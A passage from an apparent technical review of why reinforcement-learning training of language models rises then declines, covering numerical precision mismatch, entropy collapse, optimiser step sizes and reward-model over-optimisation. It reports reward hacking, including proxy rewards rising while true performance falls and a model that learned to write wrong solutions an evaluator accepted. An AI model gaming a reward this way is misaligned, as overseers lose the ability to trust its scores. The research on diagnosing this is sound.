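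They compared bfloat16 (BF16) with FP16, another 16-bit format that covers a narrower range of values but is eight times as precise.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84% | Fell |
| GRPO with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Fell |
| GRPO with a correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stayed stable |
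| Plain policy gradient with a correction for each whole answer | FP16 | 99% | Stayed stable |

Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat. The corrections multiply each token's or answer's contribution by π/μ, with limits on extreme values in the BF16 runs. The whole-answer correction kept GRPO stable in BF16 but slowed learning.

The GRPO runs in BF16 show rise-then-decay in the strict sense, and accumulated sampling noise is an unlikely cause. All runs sampled the same number of answers per problem, so the FP16 runs had similar sampling noise when they passed 73%, yet they kept improving. Qi and colleagues also switched only the sampling software to a 32-bit format, leaving the training software in BF16. The run became fully stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long.

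The same switch to FP16 prevented a collapse at about step 600 in a model trained with low-rank adapters and another at about step 150 in a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama.

### When better precision isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues found a collapse that FP16 didn't prevent. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, about when the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened. An FP16 run collapsed similarly.

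Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps, down to a tenth of its original value, prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only postponed it. In this model, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110. Zhang and colleagues treated this surge as a warning because they had proved that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length.

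This result also fits the noise explanation, since smaller steps reduce the harm noise does. The measured gradient grew during training, although the true gradient should have shrunk as the model learned, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that noise was making up more of the measured gradient. But the noise in Liang and colleagues' model is constant, while here it seems to have grown.

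With a learning rate ten times lower throughout, the mismatch stayed small and accuracy rose suddenly at around step 1,500. If the mismatch were a systematic error of fixed size, accuracy should have followed the original curve more slowly and collapsed at around step 3,000. The mismatch therefore seems to result partly from large updates, as well as causing bad ones.

Repeating the training problems too often doesn't explain the collapse. A run with only a quarter of the problems collapsed later than the run with all of them.

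The clearest warning sign of a mismatch is a growing difference between the probabilities the two programs give to the same tokens. Qi and colleagues saw this difference grow before every collapse in their tests. In extreme cases, one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0, even though both used the same weights. Noise in flat directions wouldn't produce such a disagreement.

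Other fixes make the two programs agree more closely. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes efforts to make the programs' results identical to the last bit. It also covers a method for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The method records which parts the sampling software used and makes the training software use the same ones.

### Loss of variety in the answers

GRPO often makes a model's answers less varied, a problem known as entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are, and it is zero if the model always picks the same token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one update changes it. In a simplified model where every choice has its own adjustable score,

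ΔH ≈ −α · Cov( log p, p·A )

where H is the entropy, p is the probability of a choice and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely choices tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time. The right answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the wrong answer −0.9, so the covariance is about 0.036 and entropy falls. If the less likely answer is the right one, the covariance is about −0.036 and entropy rises by the same amount. GRPO mostly lowers entropy because pretrained models are usually right more often when they are confident.

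Learning can then stop as the sampled answers become more alike. In more groups, every answer gets the same reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. The model also stops finding solutions that it rarely tried before.

Cui and colleagues followed 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 gradient steps each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. Validation performance, R, closely followed the curve

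R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. As entropy falls to zero, performance rises to a ceiling of b − a.

This formula has no peak, so if it holds throughout a run, losing entropy can explain why reward stops rising but not why it falls. Cui and colleagues saw plateaus and no general decline across all of these runs. That is also evidence against treating rise-then-decay as the normal outcome of GRPO, although they tracked validation scores and excluded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

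A few tokens cause much of the entropy loss. In the first step for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. KL-Cov, one of the fixes that Cui and colleagues propose, applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. It kept entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary GRPO and raised the average score on seven maths tests from 38.6 to 40.6. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

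More entropy isn't always better. Cui and colleagues also tried a looser clip, which lets unlikely tokens in good answers gain probability faster. It raised entropy and improved early performance, but training later became unstable and performance declined.

*UloRL* (2025) traces the drop in entropy to overtraining on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In tests on three models, leaving those tokens out of the updates made entropy rise during training.

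Measuring entropy on the training prompts can help distinguish entropy collapse from accumulated noise. If entropy collapse is the cause, entropy should approach zero before reward stops improving. Under ES, reward can decay without this drop in entropy. When Ba and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, its entropy on a separate set of science questions fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES.

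### Collapse in tasks with several turns

Training can fail more abruptly when a model acts as an agent, taking several turns in a game or on a website before it receives a reward. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) calls one such failure the Echo Trap. The model finds a line of reasoning that earns rewards and repeats it more often. Its attempts become nearly identical, so their rewards provide little information about what to improve. Eventually the gradients spike and performance collapses, usually permanently.

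They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on simple games, using batches of eight starting positions with 16 attempts at each. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a slippery grid where moves don't always go as planned. With PPO, GRPO's predecessor, the variation in reward dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was nearly optimal. The average reward collapsed and the gradients spiked at around step 90. In a game of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, the variation in reward was lowest at around step 70, reward peaked at step 120 and the gradients spiked at step 170.

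The fix was to train only on starting positions where the rewards varied most. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The benefit was smaller under GRPO.

Constant noise is a less likely explanation if the variation between attempts drops 50 steps before the reward does, because the noise from sampling them has probably dropped too. It could still explain a slow decline in a run where this variation stays level.

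GRPO can also amplify tiny reward differences. Suppose all 16 attempts fail, but one also gets a 0.1 penalty for breaking the required format. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of about −3.9, the same as if it were the only one to fail the game.

The same research group later found that reasoning can stop depending on the problem even when entropy stays high. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety of a model's reasoning into two parts:

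H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how varied the reasoning is for a given prompt, and researchers usually track this quantity. I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. H(Z | X) could be high while I(X; Z) is low if the model writes many different-looking passages for each prompt but draws them from the same stock for all prompts.

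The paper explains this by comparing two parts of the gradient. The part from rewards is at most a constant times the standard deviation of rewards within a prompt, while the part from KL and entropy terms stays about the same size whatever the rewards are. When the rewards are nearly equal, the KL and entropy part dominates and pushes the reasoning towards generic text.

One can detect the problem by checking how often the model gives a piece of reasoning a higher probability under the prompt that produced it than under any other prompt. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, a related measure correlated with final performance at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

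Data preparation can also cause a collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. When it split each interaction into several training examples, the examples shared long openings and training collapsed quickly. Using only one turn from each interaction fixed the problem. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes another fix, discarding interactions that contain "void turns", in which the model neither makes a usable tool call nor gives a final answer.

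### Retraining on reward-weighted samples

A model can lose variety even faster if it repeatedly retrains on its own best outputs. In *SIFR*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in flow models, which turn random noise into images by following a learned velocity at each point. In each round, the model generates images and retrains on them, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards.

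If every round worked perfectly, the probability of an image x after k rounds would be proportional to

r(x)ᵏ · p₀(x)

where r(x) is its reward and p₀(x) its original probability. An image with a reward of 1.1 would gain on an equally likely one with a reward of 1.0 by a factor of about 117 after 50 rounds and 13,800 after 100. Soon the model would produce little except its highest-scoring images.

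However, this calculation predicts a loss of variety, not a fall in reward, because shifting probability towards higher-scoring images raises the average reward in every round. The reward can fall only if the retraining goes wrong, perhaps because the model learns from an increasingly narrow set of its own flawed samples.

Liao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, to score well on a model that predicts which images people prefer. Each round used 48 prompts with 24 images each. Training collapsed when they gave positive weights to above-average images and ignored the rest. It also collapsed when they added a penalty for moving the image model too far from a recent version of itself.

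Their fix gives below-average images negative weights, so that the model learns to avoid them, and adjusts the penalty to keep the model's movement within a set limit. With this method, a 64-billion-parameter model was still improving after 2,000 rounds. The method took about a quarter of the time to pass the score at which two earlier methods had levelled off.

Taking more samples per round would probably reduce the noise in flat directions, but not the concentration on high-scoring images, because the formula already assumes perfect sampling. Ordinary GRPO is less prone to this concentration because it already gives below-average answers negative advantages.

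### Pushing wrong answers down too far

Negative advantages are also risky because lowering the probability of wrong answers can lower the probability of right ones, an effect called likelihood displacement. Right and wrong answers often share most of their steps, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so penalizing a wrong answer also penalizes the steps it shares with right ones.

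In the earlier group of eight, the two right answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. If a valid step appears in all six wrong answers but in only one of the right ones, its total advantage is 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so the update makes the step less likely.

This alone needn't lower the reward. Answers with the step failed more often in that group, so avoiding it might help. A small enough update along the exact gradient of the mean reward can't lower that reward. The reward can fall if updates are too large, if they use answers from an older version of the model, or if they damage performance on other prompts whose answers use the same step.

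The clip gives limited protection because it resets with each batch. If a token's probability falls by 20% in each of ten batches, it ends at about 11% of its original value.

Liao and colleagues provide related evidence from image models. Their training loss is a squared error, and a negative weight reverses its sign, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making its predictions more and more extreme. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium collapsed when they used negative weights with no limit on movement, but it trained stably with a limit. They also mention work on removing unwanted knowledge from language models, where lowering the probability of selected text without limit can make the whole model collapse.

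These experiments show that unlimited negative updates are dangerous, but not that they lower the probability of correct answers under GRPO. To test that, one could save a set of correct answers from the reward peak and track their probabilities afterwards. A drop alone wouldn't identify the cause, because accumulated noise could also make those answers less likely. If negative updates are the cause, the drop should be smaller when the penalty on wrong answers is weaker.

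### Earlier collapses in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers saw similar failures in game-playing and simulated-robot agents before these failures became common in language models. In 2023, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood described policy collapse and traced it partly to Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. By default, Adam averages the gradient's direction over roughly the last ten steps and its size over roughly the last thousand, then divides the update by that average size.

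This can produce oversized steps after a quiet period. If the gradient stays near zero for a long time and then jumps to a steady new level, the average that sets the update's direction adapts quickly, but the average that estimates the gradient's size adapts slowly. Within about a dozen steps, updates reach about 6.5 times their normal length. If both averages cover the same period, updates never exceed their normal length in this example. Dohare and colleagues found that matching the two periods largely prevented the collapse, and that strongly penalising large weights often helped.

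Moalla and colleagues (2024) studied another cause, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn. In PPO agents, the networks' internal signals became less varied, the networks got worse at fitting new targets, and performance eventually collapsed. Changing a network's output for one situation also increasingly changed it for many others, so the clip stopped working properly. Training the networks to change their internal signals more slowly reduced the problem.

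Some of the same warning signs appeared in newer language-model experiments. In both *RAGEN* and *Beyond Precision*, gradients grew around the time of the collapse. Neither paper reports whether the model had lost its ability to learn. Training the collapsed model and the original on the same new task would test this. If noise had only moved the weights away from their best values, the collapsed model should learn about as fast as the original.

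### Could these causes explain the GRPO decline on GSM8K?

Several of these causes could explain the GRPO decline that Liang and colleagues attributed to curvature and noise. Their paper doesn't include the measurements needed to choose between them.

Mismatched software is possible, but would probably have a weaker effect than in Qi and colleagues' experiment, because solutions to grade-school problems usually take a few hundred tokens rather than several thousand. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gradient error that is a hundred times smaller when answers are ten times shorter.

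Entropy probably did fall, given what Ba and colleagues saw with the same model and dataset. But in their run, the accuracy of single answers rose under GRPO, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself lower the reward on GSM8K. The loss of variety might have left few groups with mixed rewards and so made another problem more likely.

Oversized optimiser steps are quite a plausible cause in this setting. The model could probably solve most of the problems from the start, so many batches may have contained little to learn from. If the program used Adam with its default settings, a batch with several newly failed problems could then have produced an unusually large update. Such updates would be most likely late in the run, after the model had learned most of the problems.

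Reward-weighted retraining and multi-turn collapse are poor candidates, because GRPO already uses negative advantages and each GSM8K problem takes one turn.

A repeat of the run could record the following at every update:

| Possible cause | What to measure | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched software | Gap between the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens | Sample in a 32-bit format |
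| Loss of variety | Entropy and the share of groups with mixed rewards | Penalise changes to high-covariance tokens |
| Oversized steps | Length of each weight update | Use equal averaging periods in Adam |
| Wrong answers pushed too far | Probability of correct answers saved at the peak | Weaken the negative advantages |
| Accumulated noise | Variation between gradients from separate batches | Use four times as many problems per update |

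The tests should all restart from the same model, saved shortly before the peak. With Adam, the last test should also halve the learning rate. If noise dominates the gradient, quadrupling the batch halves the gradient's typical size. Adam divides by that size, so the useful part of each step doubles while the random part stays the same. Halving the learning rate returns the useful part to its original size and halves the random part. If the reward still fell just as early and as far, noise would be an unlikely cause.

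Accuracy on the GSM8K problems should also be measured in both the training software and the sampling software, at the reward peak and at the end of training. Training improves the model as the training software computes it, but the reported reward may come from the sampling software. If accuracy fell in only one of them, part of the decline would come from a difference between the two programs, and the weights might be as good as before.

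## When does the reward keep rising while real performance falls?

The reward keeps rising while real performance falls when the two are aligned near the original model but not further from it. Training improves both at first. Later it makes changes that raise the reward but leave real performance the same or make it worse. A plot of real performance can then look just like the curves in Liang and colleagues' paper, even though the optimiser is still increasing the reward.

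A model with a single weight, x, can show the reward rising while real performance falls. Suppose real performance is highest at x = 1, the proxy reward is highest at x = 2, and both have a curvature of 1. Training starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and no noise, so each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 2. The proxy reward rises at every step. Real performance peaks at about step 7, when x passes 1, and then falls back to its starting value.

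This example has no noise, and with only one direction it can't have uneven curvature. Halving the step size delays the peak to about step 14 but leaves the fall just as deep. In the quadratic noise model, halving the step size would roughly halve the fall.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers first measured this pattern carefully in reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, then used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

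They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as the outputs moved away from the original model's. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R, measured from its starting value, closely followed

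R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for PPO

α sets the early gain, β sets how quickly it erodes, and both are fitted to the data. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward R equals βd. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and raises it to 1.79.

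Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed under PPO, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Best-of-n sampling never changes the weights, so noisy updates and the curvature of the weight landscape can't have caused the decline in real performance under best-of-n.

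Random errors in the proxy probably can't explain the fall either. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with a higher proxy reward still raises the gold reward on average. When the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

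### What later studies confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that under a simplified model the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

Once K passes about log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold reward closely followed √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. √log M rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase, so adding data helps only slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not training.

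Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models on creative writing. At each step the model wrote pairs of stories, a judge model picked the better one, and the update made that story more likely relative to the other. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results using Elo scores, which are computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess.

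With a 4-billion-parameter writer and a judge of the same size that reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the best version of the writer would beat the final one about 85% of the time. The average fall was smaller, at 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answered directly. Measuring from the highest of 47 ratings, picked after the fact, exaggerates these falls somewhat.

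Larger judges generally led to better stories, which agrees with the earlier work. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably predict how useful it was in training. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet training with direct judges produced a higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons. The gold judge also answered directly, which may partly explain this result. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from training with a direct judge in only 42.

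The writer's size also seemed to matter more than before. Under reasoning judges, the gold rating peaked at around step 130 for the largest writer, step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one and near the end for the two smallest. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared KL divergences, so the two results don't directly conflict.

The KL divergence from the original model at which over-optimisation begins varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, when trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without immediately collapsing.

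### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

A model can also supply its own reward. In the most common method, it answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most frequent one gets a reward of 1. This requires no answer key, but it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives an early account of how training on a self-assigned reward fails. On DAPO, a large set of maths problems, performance peaked, and then the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed.

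He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied the pattern most thoroughly in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Training with majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training with the true answers. The reward then kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers for five self-generated rewards, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

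The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards confident predictions of each token. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Two rewards for low entropy led to repetitive text.

Other studies found similar reversals:

- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty training first raised and then substantially lowered accuracy on the training batches themselves, so poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation.
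- In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote accuracy declined sharply for three Qwen models trained on MATH. It stayed stable when the reward depended on agreement between a question and a rephrased version.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Late in training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Using true answers for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

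*No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the decline in performance under confidence rewards to falling entropy. He et al. doubt that entropy determines when a run fails, because their base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner.

### Why agreement alone doesn't explain the fall

He and colleagues' explanation is that these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, a complete update multiplies the answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β is 1, the answer's probability rises from 40% to 64% after one complete update and to 99% after five. Real updates are smaller but change the probability in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

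If every majority answer stays the same, however, accuracy should rise and level off. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60% of problems, 70% of individual answers to those problems are correct, and the model never solves the other 40% of problems. Average accuracy starts at 42%, rises to 60% and stays there.

When a model trains on only a few problems, its accuracy often levels off without collapsing. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition. Agreement quickly approached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did.

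Accuracy can still fall to zero on a small set if the majority answer is wrong on almost every problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case on the AIME 2025 problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly consistent as its accuracy went to zero. But for accuracy to rise first and then collapse on a large set, wrong answers have to spread to problems the model used to get right.

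### How wrong answers spread

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. In a simplified model with two possible answers per problem, the log-odds of one answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. The shared part could be a general preference for one answer. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v collects signal from every problem.

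While the model is undecided, a small shared preference grows. With three sampled answers per problem, "undecided" means a probability between about 21% and 79%. Once the model is confident, the shared preference shrinks. A larger N slows the learning of each individual problem, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the initial size of the shared preference and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance, because the model gave the same answer to every problem.

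Ding also tested the cause directly, in a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and putting the direction back made it collapse. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a tiny network with only two possible answers. Even there, predictions based on the starting network matched the outcome in only 71% of cases.

Sampling noise plays a minor part in this account. It can create the first slight preference, but so could a small imbalance in the original model. Batch size affects the threshold N_c only through ln(1/δ), which was roughly 2.6 in Ding's simulations, so quadrupling the batch would raise N_c by about a quarter. By contrast, in the quadratic noise model, four times as many samples would remove about three-quarters of the fall.

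Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that wrong labels needn't do much harm by themselves. They compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on true answers, using the same sampled answers. For all five models they tested, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

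The errors cancelled because they differed from problem to problem. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, changed it substantially. Wilson and colleagues still found that training with true answers gave better final results.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' result. It reports that ignoring problems whose majority answer was wrong stabilised training, and that label accuracy had been falling before performance dropped sharply. Both papers could be right if the errors are mostly unrelated early on and become shared later. Repeating Wilson and colleagues' comparison just before a collapse would test this.

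A model's own judgement can work better as a reward when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues had models check their own Countdown solutions. The accuracy of their judgements dipped around step 200, then recovered, while the true reward kept rising.

### When the best possible score is a bad answer

In some cases, the model that maximises the reward performs poorly. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares rewarding correct answers with rewarding answers that were already likely under the original model. The second approach is called distribution sharpening because it concentrates the model's probability on those likely answers.

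Likelihood favours short answers because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token can only lower it. A careful 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 95% has an overall probability of about 0.00004, while a careless five-token answer at 50% per token has a probability of 0.03, nearly 900 times higher.

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sharpening reward rose steadily while validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. Answers also got shorter. To test whether the shorter answers caused the drop, Mittal and colleagues trained some 3-billion-parameter models on answers of fixed length, scoring every token up to the limit. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 58.3% before training.

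| Reward | Length in training | Early-stopped model | Model after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Variable | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Likelihood | Fixed | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answer | Variable | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct answer | Fixed | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Fixing the length prevented most of the collapse, and rewarding correct answers prevented all of it. The runs used the same training method, so noisy updates are an unlikely cause. Better optimisation would only have made the sharpening runs reach their bad optimum sooner.

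### What to record during a run

Diagnosing a decline requires measuring both the exact reward that training optimises and true accuracy, using the current model on all the training prompts. If only accuracy falls, the reward is at fault. If both fall, the run shows rise-then-decay in the strict sense. Where true answers are scarce, accuracy can be measured on a small labelled sample, as long as it is large enough to show the decline.

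Several other measurements help to narrow down the cause:

| What to measure | If the reward is at fault | If noise causes the decay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answers | May fall before overall performance | No particular reason to fall first |
| Share of different problems given the same answer | Rises if a shared preference takes over | No particular reason to rise |
| Length and repetition | May change steadily in the direction the reward favours | No consistent direction |
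| Depth of the fall with a larger batch | Changes little, though the fall may be delayed | Much smaller |

KL divergence is less useful for this purpose because it also grows in successful runs, but a sudden jump is a reason to inspect the model's answers.

Researchers could also resume training from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, using a reward based on the true answers and keeping the batch size and learning rate the same. If accuracy kept rising, the original reward probably caused the decline. If accuracy still fell, they would need to check for noise or a fault in the updates.

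Liang and colleagues' curves show a fall in the task reward itself, so a proxy that keeps rising can't explain them.
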